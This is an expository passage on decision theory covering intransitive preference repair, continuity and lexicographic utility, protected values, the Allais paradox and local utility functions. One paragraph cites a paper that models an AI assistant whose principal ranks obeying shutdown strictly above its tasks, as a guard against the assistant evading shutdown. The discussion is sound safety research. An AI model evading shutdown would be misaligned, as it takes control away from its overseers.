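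The two repairs can disagree about which option is best. Under the logistic model, the difference in utility between two options equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, which can serve as a measure of preference strength. Participant 27's majorities of 65%, 90% and 60% then correspond to strengths of about 0.62, 2.20 and 0.41. Reversing the weakest preference puts the \$400 gamble first, followed by the \$425 and \$450 gambles. Least squares puts the \$425 gamble first, because the participant's preference for it over the \$450 gamble is much stronger than their preference for the \$400 gamble over it. That ranking contradicts two of the participant's three majority choices, while the other contradicts only one.

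Minimum reversal is more sensitive to small errors than least squares. If the flat-hunter's preference for C over A were 2.1 instead of 1, the weakest preference would be B over C. Reversing it gives the order C, A, B, so C moves from last place to first. Least squares would still rank A highest, with C slightly above B.

It is also much harder to compute. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders, and twenty have more than two quintillion. There are better methods than checking every order, but the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve large cases quickly. Least squares only requires solving a system of linear equations. The difficulty hardly matters for three flats or ten gambles, but for thousands of films it might limit which repair a modeller can use.

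### Keeping only what no third option upsets

Nishimura (2012) proposed a more cautious rule for inferring what is better for a person from nontransitive preferences. The transitive core ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ only if, for every option $z$,

$$z \succsim x \Rightarrow z \succsim y \qquad \text{and} \qquad y \succsim z \Rightarrow x \succsim z.$$

The core ranks $x$ as at least as good as $y$ only if anything at least as good as $x$ is also at least as good as $y$, and $x$ is at least as good as anything that $y$ is at least as good as. The flat-hunter's preference for A over B fails this test because C is better than A but worse than B. The preference for C over A fails because of B, and the preference for B over C fails because of A. The core therefore keeps none of the three comparisons and leaves the flats unranked.

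If the flat-hunter also ranks a damp basement, D, below the other three flats, the core keeps those three comparisons, because no comparison with a third flat contradicts them. The resulting ranking is incomplete but transitive, so a set of utility functions can represent it. Every function in the set ranks D last, but the functions order the other three flats differently.

The core is more informative about differences too small to notice. Luce's coffee drinker is indifferent between cups with 0 and 40 grains of sugar, and between cups with 40 and 80, but prefers 0 to 80. The core therefore ranks the unsweetened cup strictly above the cup with 40 grains, recovering a preference that the drinker couldn't express by comparing those two cups directly.

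Least squares and minimum reversal both rank A above C, although the flat-hunter chose C over A. If that choice was just a mistake made when tired, it is reasonable to overrule it, and the core discards two good comparisons because of one bad one. But if the flat-hunter chooses C over A quickly every time, the ranking of A above C comes from the repair method. A modeller who doesn't want to add such a ranking can use the core to rule out the basement, but still has to ask the flat-hunter how to choose among the other three.

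## Continuity and values that resist trade-offs

A person can rank every option without cycles and still have no utility function. This happens if they care about one thing so much that they refuse even the smallest risk to it for any gain in something less important. The continuity axiom rules out such preferences.

Fishburn gives an example that makes continuity look absurd. Suppose someone prefers winning \$2 to winning \$1, and winning \$1 to being executed. Continuity implies that this person would accept some nonzero chance of execution to win \$2 instead of \$1, but many people would say that no such risk is worth taking.

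The usual reply is that people run such risks all the time. Francis, in *Summary: A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, points out that a car might kill you on the way to the shops, but that it would be unreasonable to stay at home and run out of toilet paper to avoid that risk. A defender of the strict priority could answer that the shopper isn't thinking about cars, or that staying at home has its own dangers. But someone who gave survival strict priority would check which option was safer before every errand, and hardly anyone does.

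The continuity axiom requires less than it seems to. Suppose a person assigns a utility of 1 to \$1, 2 to \$2 and minus 10 billion to execution. They would risk execution for the extra dollar only if the probability of execution were below about one in 10 billion. They would therefore refuse a risk of one in a billion, but their preferences still satisfy continuity.

Continuity can fail even when no outcome involves death. In another of Fishburn's examples, a person chooses between \$10,000,000 for certain and a gamble that pays \$10,000,020 if a fair coin lands heads at least once before the $n$th toss, and nothing otherwise. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take the gamble once $n$ reached 20. Someone who prefers the certain sum for every $n$ violates continuity.

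### Utilities compared in order

To see why a strict priority rules out a single utility function, suppose that some $u$ did represent the person who refuses every risk of execution. Let $g$ be the gain in utility from \$1 to \$2, and $D$ the loss from \$1 to execution. Compared with \$1 for certain, a gamble on \$2 with a chance $\varepsilon$ of execution changes expected utility by

$$(1-\varepsilon)g - \varepsilon D.$$

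This is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $g/(g+D)$. Since $g$ and $D$ are positive and finite, that threshold is above zero, and the function implies that the person accepts any risk smaller than it.

Unlike someone who violates only independence, a person who always puts survival ahead of money can't rank lotteries on a numerical scale, even one that doesn't average over outcomes. For every probability of survival above zero, they prefer getting \$2 if they survive to getting \$1 if they survive, so the scale would need a gap between the numbers for those two lotteries. The gaps for different probabilities can't overlap, because the safer lottery always ranks higher. Each gap would therefore have to contain a different fraction, but there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

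If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, a list of utilities compared in order, like letters in a dictionary, can represent them. Each utility matters only if the options tie on all the earlier ones, and each is still averaged by probability. Fishburn recounts that von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned this possibility and that Melvin Hausner worked it out in 1954. With finitely many outcomes, the list never needs more utilities than there are outcomes.

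In the following example, the first level is 0 for surviving and −1 for dying, and the second is the number of dollars won. The options appear from best to worst.

| Option | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for \$3 or nothing | 0 | 1.5 |
| \$1 for certain | 0 | 1 |
| No money, one-in-two-million risk of death | −0.0000005 | 0 |
| \$1 million, one-in-a-million risk of death | −0.000001 | 999,999 |
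| \$2, one-in-a-million risk of death | −0.000001 | about 2 |

The person chooses by money between the first two options and between the last two, because the risks within each pair are equal. Money has no influence on the other comparisons, so the person would rather have nothing than a million dollars if that lowers the risk of death by one in two million. Real options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so a strict priority for survival would leave money, comfort and friendship with almost no influence on what the person did.

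Treating risks as equal when they are close, say within one in a million, is an obvious repair, but it can produce a cycle in the same way as Tversky's gambles did. Suppose the person can have \$1 with no risk, \$2 with a risk of 0.6 in a million, or \$3 with a risk of 1.2 in a million. They prefer \$2 to \$1 and \$3 to \$2, since the risks count as equal. But they prefer \$1 to \$3, because those risks differ by more than one in a million.

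### Protected values

People claim that some of their values have strict priority, meaning that no amount of one good could make up for losing any of another. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that these "protected values" express absolute rules about actions, not consequences. Philip Tetlock and colleagues wrote of "sacred values", which a community treats as infinitely important. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues report that people responded with moral outrage when Tetlock's group asked them to consider trading such values for money, and with "moral cleansing", or efforts to reaffirm their commitment to the value.

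Such claims make it hard to combine many people's utilities. If 999 people would pay \$10 each to save a forest and one person says it is worth more than any sum, the average is infinite. If another person says the same about the jobs that logging would create, both averages are infinite, and comparing them can't show which option is better.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firmly people hold to these claims. They asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest or dumping a factory's waste in a river. On average, 57% of the students said that an action was unacceptable however great the benefits. The students then tried to think of benefits that would justify the actions they had ruled out. They succeeded for about half of these actions but withdrew only about 10% of their refusals.

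Some students may have thought of their own examples as fantasies, which could explain the apparent inconsistency of naming a benefit that would justify an action while maintaining that nothing would. In a later experiment, Baron and Leshner asked about conflicts between two protected values, and people tended to feel that these didn't happen in reality. When people refuse a trade-off because they believe the situation doesn't occur, a utility function can represent their refusal without any infinite weight.

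Baron and Leshner also tested continuity, which is about what happens as the risk shrinks. People claimed that the amount of harm didn't affect their protected values, but they expressed those values less often when the harm was smaller or less likely. Baron and Leshner suggest that people who call a value absolute have in mind a violation of a certain size and probability. This is evidence that the people whose refusals weakened don't give these values strict priority, but it doesn't show that everyone's refusals would weaken. The experiments also recorded what people said, not what they did when something was at stake.

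Rephrasing a question has less effect than lowering the probability. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that people with strong protected values were immune to changes in wording, while people with few protected values were strongly affected. *Preference reversals* and similar findings might have led one to expect both groups to change their answers. Refusals that survive rewording but weaken as the risk falls are roughly what one would expect from someone who gives a value a very large but finite weight.

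A list of utilities wouldn't always fit protected values better than a single function. If saving forests came first on someone's list, they would destroy one forest to prevent the destruction of two. People with protected values are less willing than others to do this. In three experiments, Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that these values were associated with a stronger aversion to causing harm than to letting it happen. By contrast, *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that protected values were linked more to duties to act than to prohibitions. In both cases the person seems to care about their own conduct as well as the fate of the forests, so a modeller would have to include who did what in the description of each outcome.

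Baron and Leshner accept that people surely violate their protected values in daily life, but add that people may regret the violation rather than give up the value. The shopper who crosses the road is therefore good evidence that strict priority doesn't describe behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the shopper would endorse on reflection.

There is little direct evidence on the continuity axiom. Fishburn wrote in 1988 that there was almost no experimental evidence of its failure. Experimenters can't expose people to a real risk of execution, and people are unlikely to give strict priority to the few dollars that experimenters can offer.

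### How strong forms of continuity force completeness

When preferences may be incomplete, the continuity axiom splits into separate conditions. Two of them, which McCarthy and Mikkola (2017) call "closed" and "open" in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, together imply that a person can rank every pair of options.

The closed condition says that a weak preference survives in the limit. If $ap + (1-a)q \succsim r$ for every $a$ above zero, however small, then $q \succsim r$. The open condition says that a strict preference survives a small enough disturbance. If $p \succ q$, then for any third lottery $r$ there is some $\varepsilon$ above zero such that

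$$(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon r \succ q.$$

Schmeidler (1971) proved a general theorem about conditions of this kind in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*. *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness* (Giarlotta and Watson, 2020) states the theorem as follows. A person's preferences are complete if they are transitive, satisfy both kinds of continuity, and include at least one strict preference, provided that the options form a connected space. A space is connected if it doesn't fall into separate pieces. A list of three flats isn't connected, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The set of lotteries over the flats is connected, because the probabilities can change gradually.

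Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proved the corresponding result for lotteries over finitely many outcomes. Given transitivity, independence and at least one strict preference, any two of the closed condition, the open condition and completeness imply the third.

The flat-hunter with two utility functions shows why. Flat $x$ scores (10, 3) and flat $y$ scores (4, 8), so they are unranked. A damp basement scores (2, 1), which is worse than both. Consider a lottery between the basement and $x$, with the chance of $x$ rising from zero to one. The lottery starts out worse than both flats, but once $x$ is certain it no longer is, since $x$ is not worse than itself. So there must be a last point before the lottery stops being worse than both.

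By the closed condition, $x$ and $y$ are each at least as good as the lottery at that point. If one flat were exactly as good as the lottery, the other would be at least as good as that flat, and $x$ and $y$ would have a ranking. Otherwise, both flats are strictly better than the lottery. By the open condition, they remain better if the chance of $x$ rises slightly more, which contradicts this being the last point. So $x$ and $y$ must have a ranking.

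In the flat-hunter's case, the last point comes when the chance of $x$ is exactly 1/4. The lottery then scores (4, 1.5), which ties with $y$ on the first function and scores lower on the second, so $y$ is better. With any greater chance of $x$, the lottery scores higher than $y$ on the first function and the pair becomes unranked, so the open condition fails at 1/4.

A set of utility functions therefore has to give up both the open condition and the ordinary continuity axiom if an option can count as better despite a tie on one function. Flat $y$ is better than the lottery at (4, 1.5), which is better than the basement, yet no mixture of $y$ with the basement is better than the lottery, because any chance of the basement pulls the first score below 4. The modeller could instead call an option better only if every function ranks it higher. That keeps the open condition for a finite set of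 functions but gives up the closed one, and it leaves $y$ unranked against the lottery at (4, 1.5).

McCarthy and Mikkola find the two conditions about equally plausible in the abstract, and regard the conflict as an impossibility result. They mention that one could take it as a new argument for completeness, or even against independence. Weakening independence may not remove the conflict, though, because Karni and Safra (2015), in *Continuity, completeness, betweenness and cone-monotonicity*, get the same result from betweenness, a weaker axiom. Changing the definition of weak preference does help. The definition in Karni (2011), *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences*, allows incomplete preferences while keeping all the continuity properties of complete ones.

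The argument for completeness seems weak to anyone who already doubts completeness. The flat-hunter's preferences violate the open condition only where two options tie exactly on one function, and no interview could locate such a point. The flat-hunter also doesn't treat anything as infinitely important. A tiny loss on the first function leaves the two options unranked, whereas it would reverse the ranking for someone who gave that function strict priority.

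### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Keeping continuity can cause the opposite problem, where a remote possibility outweighs everything else. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of living any longer.

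Each trade looks like a bargain, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for ranking such prospects must have at least one of three features:

- It is reckless, meaning that it gives up any sure payoff, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently large one.
- It is timid, meaning that it sometimes refuses a slight drop in probability however much the payoff grows.
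- It is not transitive.

The proof has the same structure as the devil's trades. If a theory isn't timid, there is always a larger payoff that justifies another small drop in probability, and a finite number of drops can lower the probability to any level above zero. By transitivity, the last prospect is then better than the first.

For someone who maximises expected utility, the choice between recklessness and timidity depends on whether utility has an upper limit. If each year of life adds the same amount, each trade multiplies expected utility by $10 \times 0.999 = 9.99$, and the person accepts all 50,000. Continuity alone doesn't commit the person to accepting them all. It requires only that some chance of a better prize, short of certainty, be better than a sure year. If getting nothing has utility 0, the chance must exceed the utility of the year divided by the utility of the prize,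 and this threshold falls towards zero only if the prizes can keep growing in utility without limit.

Suppose instead that $x$ years have a utility of $x/(x+100)$, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The person accepts five trades, which give them about a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. They refuse the sixth, and would refuse it even for a billion times as many years, because the utility of 100,000 years is already within a thousandth of the limit. Beckstead and Thomas think an upper limit might be defensible for years of happy life, though they doubt it. They find a limit on the badness of extra years of suffering even harder to believe.

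A person who puts survival first on a list of utilities is still as timid as anyone can be, because they refuse the very first trade. Recklessness tends to conflict with continuity once infinite payoffs are possible. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every guaranteed finite one, whereas continuity requires the finite payoff to be better when that chance is small enough.

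A function fitted to a finite list of outcomes has a highest and a lowest utility, so it is bounded. Someone choosing between flats will never face the devil's offer. The problem arises when a modeller extends the function to much larger outcomes by assuming, for example, that every additional year or life counts as much as the last.

### What a finite set of answers can show

Unlike transitivity, which three choices can contradict, continuity is compatible with any number of refused risks, because it requires only that some risk be acceptable. Someone who refuses a risk of one in a million might accept one in a billion or, failing that, one in a trillion. Fishburn notes that continuity differs in logical status from the ordering and independence axioms, and that many theorists regard it as more a technical convenience than a requirement of rationality.

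Suppose an interviewer asks a thousand questions about money and the risk of death. Where the options differ in risk, they differ by at least one in a million, and their average payouts never differ by more than \$10,000. A person who always puts safety first gives the same answers as one who counts a death as equivalent to losing \$20 billion, because the second person counts even a one-in-a-million risk as a \$20,000 loss, which is more than any difference in average payout. Valuing a death at any amount above \$10 billion would produce the same answers.

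The interviewer could then ask about a risk of one in a billion for \$100. Accepting would rule out a strict priority and would imply that the person values a death at no more than \$100 billion. Refusing would only raise the minimum value from \$10 billion to \$100 billion. Even acceptance is hard to interpret, since few people have a feel for so small a probability, and the person may have treated it as zero.

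The modeller can therefore infer a minimum weight from the answers, but not that the weight is infinite. A single function with a large finite weight is usually more sensible, because money then determines the choice when the difference in risk is negligible. The two models give different results only for smaller risks or larger sums than those in the interview, and the modeller should say that the answers don't show which model is right in those cases.

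A designer who wants a strict priority can stipulate one instead of inferring it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a human who gives instructions to an AI assistant and whose utilities violate continuity. The human ranks obeying a shutdown instruction strictly above the assistant's other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks can justify evading shutdown. This works well if every action either obeys the instruction or doesn't. If the assistant could only estimate its chance of obeying, the strict priority would make it sacrifice any amount of useful work for the slightest increase in that chance.

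## Independence and gambles judged as wholes

An expected utility is a sum over a gamble's possible outcomes, so a 10% chance of a prize contributes the same amount whatever happens in the other 90% of cases. The independence axiom justifies this. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate the axiom. Fishburn credits Allais's work with much of the later awareness that people's reasoned judgments often conflict with expected utility theory.

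### Allais's two problems

The common-consequence problem asks for two choices. The first is between A and B, and the second is between C and D.

- A: \$1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- C: an 11% chance of \$1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of \$5 million, otherwise nothing

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, give A and D as the typical answers. Let nothing have a utility of 0, and write $u(1)$ and $u(5)$ for the utilities of one and five million. Preferring A to B means that

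$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1), \quad \text{or} \quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5).$$

Preferring D to C means that $0.10\,u(5) > 0.11\,u(1)$. No utilities satisfy both conditions.

The common-ratio problem is simpler. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the answers of 95 people, with prizes in Israeli pounds. When the choice was between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% of them took the sure sum. When it was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% took the chance of 4,000. More than half gave both of these answers. But the second choice only divides the chances in the first by four. The two answers require

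$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000) \quad \text{and} \quad 0.2\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000),$$

and multiplying the second condition by four contradicts the first. As with a cycle, a set of utility functions doesn't help either, because every function would have to rank the sure sum and the 80% chance equally.

This is a problem for anyone who measures utility by interview. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0 and winning 4,000 has utility 1. An interviewer who asked about the sure sum would conclude that 3,000 has a utility above 0.8, while one who asked about the smaller chances would conclude that it is below 0.8. *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations* (Machina, 1985) includes a "utility evaluation effect" of this kind among four systematic violations of independence. The others are Allais's two problems and an oversensitivity to changes in small probabilities.

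### Whether the common part should matter

The standard defence of independence imagines a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| B | nothing | \$5 million | \$1 million |
| C | \$1 million | \$1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | \$5 million | nothing |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the first eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. So any reason to prefer A to B must come from the first eleven tickets, and it is equally a reason to prefer C to D.

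The defence relies on the fact that only one of the outcomes can occur. Milk may be worth more to someone who also has cereal, because they can have both at once. But nobody receives the prizes on ticket 5 and ticket 50 together, so it seems one prize can't make the other more or less valuable. The statistician Leonard Savage used this table to revise his own answers, though not everyone who sees it changes theirs.

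A similar argument applies to the common-ratio problem. Suppose a game ends with nothing 75% of the time, and otherwise lets the player choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. A player who prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000 will plan to gamble if the game continues. Once it does, the same player will want the sure sum. They have changed their mind after learning only that the game continued, which the plan already assumed.

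Allais replied that people choose before the draw, when they face a whole distribution of outcomes, so certainty can matter in itself. Someone who picks A can start planning around a million dollars. B, C and D offer no such security, so only the choice between A and B can involve giving it up. Allais thought that a rational person could care about the spread of the outcomes' psychological values as well as their average. He required consistent rankings, respect for the probabilities, and a preference for gambles that are better whatever happens, but not independence.

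A crude version of his idea scores each gamble by its average payout minus 0.15 times its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The sure 3,000 scores 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000 scores $3{,}200 - 0.15 \times 1{,}600 = 2{,}960$. The 25% chance of 3,000 scores about 555 and the 20% chance of 4,000 scores 560. The rule gives the usual answers, and because it assigns every gamble a number, it can't produce a cycle.

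A defender of independence can reply that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is a worse outcome than getting nothing when that was likely anyway. If the two outcomes get different utilities, choosing A and D violates no axiom. This seems like a fair explanation of why people choose as they do, but it makes the utility function much less useful, because the interviewer can no longer use the utility of "nothing" in one gamble to predict choices in another. The separateness argument is convincing for money but weaker for disappointment or security, which depend on what else could have happened.

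### How robust the answers are

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments on the common-consequence problem from 29 studies and called the paradox "fragile". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and to reverse when the risky lotteries split their probability equally between the best and worst outcomes. It also appears more often when experimenters present each lottery as a single list of probabilities than when they present it in stages, which suggests that some people ignore the common part once the presentation makes it obvious.

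The common-ratio effect has looked more robust. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that a 2023 survey found evidence consistent with it in 78% of 143 studies. The usual evidence is that fewer people choose the safer option once all the chances shrink by the same factor, but noise can also cause this.

Suppose someone satisfies independence and gives 3,000 a utility of 0.9 and 4,000 a utility of 1. The sure 3,000 then has a higher expected utility than an 80% chance of 4,000, by $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$. Dividing both chances by four reduces the difference to 0.025. If the person's errors stay the same size and follow the logistic model, they might choose the safer option 73% of the time when the difference is 0.1, but only 56% of the time when it is 0.025. The drop looks like a common-ratio effect, although the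 person's underlying preferences satisfy every axiom.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, therefore asked people for valuations. In the example above, people would state what sure sum is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and what prize, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, both answers are the sum $m$ for which $u(m) = 0.8\,u(4000)$. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no evidence that people gave systematically higher answers to one kind of question than to the other.

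Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that the noise in this example can bring 73% down to 56% but never below 50%. They count a common-ratio effect only if the majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one, as it did for Kahneman and Tversky. By that standard, 41% of the 143 studies show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of cases.

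Less regular noise can make a majority switch. Suppose 70% of people prefer the safer option in both problems, and the rest prefer the riskier one in both. Everyone in the larger group takes the sure sum, but only half of them take the 25% chance of 3,000. In the smaller group, a third take the sure sum by mistake, and nobody takes the 25% chance. Then 80% of people take the sure sum and 35% take the 25% chance, as Kahneman and Tversky found. But anyone who takes the sure sum in one problem and the riskier option in the other has made a mistake in one of them. If nobody makes a mistake on either question more than half the time, we should expect at most half of people to give that pair of answers. More than half of Kahneman and Tversky's 95 subjects did, though with so few people a slight excess could be luck.

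A test that allows for noise this irregular hardly ever rejects expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser who distorts probabilities, as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory assumes. The permissive test detected the violation of expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, and the majority test detected it in 9,727.

They also criticise the use of valuations. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of money, so that an 80% chance of \$100 is worth \$64 for certain. If random error adds or subtracts 1 from the utility each time, the valuations are $(8+1)^2 = 81$ and $(8-1)^2 = 49$, which average 65. If both chances are divided by four, the person states what prize at a 25% chance would be worth as much as a 20% chance of \$100. The same error then has four times the effect, and the valuations $(8+4)^2 = 144$ and $(8-4)^2 = 16$ average 80, so the averages differ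 even though the person satisfies independence.

This is a problem with comparing averages, but in this example the error makes a common-ratio effect easier to find, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none, unless the errors differed in size between the tasks. Their other test, which counts how often one valuation exceeds the other, avoids this problem but depends on how the errors in the two tasks are related.

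Both sides agree that the result depends on which gambles the experimenter uses. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested another simulated prospect-theory chooser on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The common-ratio pattern appeared in only 383 of them, and in all 383 the sure sum was within 20% of the gamble's average payout. So the effect may be common among the closely matched gambles that experimenters like to use and rare elsewhere. As with cycles, response times can help separate preferences from noise, and they identify some individuals with real common-ratio preferences.

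In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) measured both of Allais's effects across a wide range of prizes and probabilities. They found regularities that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility explains. For someone fitting a utility function, the evidence supports treating independence as a fair approximation in many choices, but not in those near a sure sum about as attractive as the gamble.

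### Local utility functions

A smooth curve looks straight when seen from close up. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, applied this idea to preferences. Suppose a function $V$ gives every lottery a number that reproduces a person's ranking. If $V$ changes smoothly with the probabilities, it is nearly linear around any given lottery, and a function that is linear in the probabilities is an expected utility. So each lottery $F$ has a local utility function $u_F$ such that, for any lottery $G$ close to $F$,

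$$V(G) - V(F) \approx \sum_x u_F(x)\,\bigl(g(x) - f(x)\bigr),$$

where $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ are the probabilities that $F$ and $G$ give to outcome $x$. As $G$ approaches $F$, the error shrinks faster than the distance between them.

To find $u_F(x)$, shift a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ to outcome $x$, reduce the other probabilities in proportion, and see how fast $V$ changes. Take a person who likes a high average payout and dislikes variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

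$$V(F) = \mu_F - k\sigma_F^2.$$

The shift raises the mean by $\varepsilon(x - \mu_F)$ and changes the variance by about $\varepsilon\bigl((x-\mu_F)^2 - \sigma_F^2\bigr)$. Leaving out the terms that don't depend on $x$, we get

$$u_F(x) = x - k(x - \mu_F)^2.$$

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2015), in *Stochastic Dominance Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, give the same formula, with $k$ equal to half their coefficient. Under $G$, the average of this function is $\mu_G - k\sigma_G^2 - k(\mu_G - \mu_F)^2$. The first two terms are $V(G)$, so the local function underestimates the advantage of $G$ over $F$ by exactly

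$$k(\mu_G - \mu_F)^2.$$

Let $k = 0.01$, and let $F$ be a coin toss between \$40 and \$60. The table compares $F$ with three other coin tosses.

| Coin toss between | True value $V$ | Average local utility at $F$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$40 and \$60 ($F$) | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| \$42 and \$62 | 51 | 50.96 | 0.04 |
| \$90 and \$110 | 99 | 74 | 25 |
| \$40 and \$160 | 64 | 39 | 25 |

A difference of 2 in the means causes an error of 0.04, while a difference of 50 causes an error of 25. In the last row, the local function also gets the ranking wrong. The toss for \$40 or \$160 pays at least as much as $F$ whichever way the coin lands, and $V$ ranks it higher, but the local function ranks it lower because it peaks at \$100 and then falls, giving \$160 a lower utility than \$60.

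A modeller can reduce the error by moving from $F$ to $G$ in several steps and using a new local function at each. Ten equal steps reduce an error of 25 to 2.5, and the error approaches zero as the steps shrink. Machina uses this to extend results about expected utility to all smooth preferences. For instance, a person dislikes every increase in spread that leaves the mean unchanged if and only if all their local utility functions are concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

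Local utilities can also account for Allais's common-consequence problem. Choosing A over B requires the utility of \$1 million to be more than 10/11 of the utility of \$5 million, while choosing D over C requires it to be less. The gambles within each pair differ in only 11% of the probability, but going from the first pair to the second moves 89% of the probability from \$1 million to nothing. The person can therefore have one local function near the sure million and a less cautious one near a 90% chance of nothing. Machina assumes that people's local functions become more risk averse as their prospects improve, and shows that this condition generates all four violations he lists.

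### Rankings that survive every mixture

Another approach is to keep a single standard for all gambles, and discard the comparisons that break it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci define the "expected utility core" of a person's preferences as the comparisons that survive mixing with anything else:

$$p \succsim^* q \iff ap + (1-a)r \succsim aq + (1-a)r \quad \text{for every } r \text{ and every } a \text{ with } 0 < a \le 1.$$

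They interpret these as the rankings the person is sure of. Kahneman and Tversky's typical respondent prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. Mixing each option with a 75% chance of nothing reverses the respondent's preference, so that preference isn't in the core.

The core also omits the preference for a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. If a person's preferences are continuous, the core satisfies independence in both directions. If it ranked the 20% chance higher, it would therefore also have to rank an 80% chance of 4,000 above a sure 3,000, which contradicts the person's preference for the sure sum. So the core leaves both pairs unranked. For the same reason, it doesn't rank A against B or C against D.

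The core is transitive and continuous, and satisfies independence, but it can have gaps. By the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, a set of utility functions can represent it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva give an example with two functions,

$$u_1(x) = -e^{-0.0002x} \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_2(x) = x^{0.8}.$$

For each function, the table shows the sure sum that would be exactly as good as the gamble, known as its certainty equivalent.

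| Option | Under $u_1$ | Under $u_2$ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

The first function ranks the safer option higher in both problems, and the second ranks the riskier one higher, so the pairs stay unranked. However, the functions disagree only over a narrow range of chances, which includes Kahneman and Tversky's 80%. Both rank the sure 3,000 higher if the chance of 4,000 is below about 79.4%, and both rank the gamble higher if the chance is above about 81.9%.

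Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci prove that if a person's preferences are smooth, the set of all the person's local utility functions represents the core.

The core can be surprisingly small. With the variance rule and $k = 0.01$, even the improvement from a coin toss for \$40 or \$60 to one for \$42 or \$62 isn't in the core. Near a sure outcome of nothing, the local function is $x - 0.01x^2$, which averages 24 for the original toss and 23.96 for the better one. So the rule ranks a 1% chance of playing the worse toss above a 1% chance of playing the better one. No sensible person would agree, so the rule is at fault. It lowers the value of rare large prizes because they add variance. Calculating the core is a useful way to find such faults.

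### Being cautious when the functions disagree

The last column of the table shows how the set of functions can produce a complete ranking again. In what Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva call cautious expected utility, a person works out a gamble's certainty equivalent under each function and takes the lowest:

$$V(p) = \min_{u} \; c(p, u).$$

Here $c(p,u)$ is the certainty equivalent of $p$ under $u$. If the set is infinite and there is no lowest value, the formula uses the greatest lower bound. The rule ranks the sure 3,000 above the 80% chance, by 3,000 to 2,904, and the 20% chance above the 25% chance, by 535 to 530. People usually make the same choices. Caution lowers the value of gambles but not of sure sums, because 3,000 for certain is worth 3,000 under any function.

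The rule extends the core by having the person take a sure sum whenever the core doesn't rank the gamble at least as high. Only one complete ranking extends the core this way and also meets some basic conditions, such as preferring more money to less, so the modeller doesn't have to choose weights for the functions.

An interviewer can narrow the set of functions by asking for certainty equivalents. If a person says an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 2,904, no function in the set can value it at less. Each further answer may exclude more functions, but a finite number of answers will usually leave some that don't belong.

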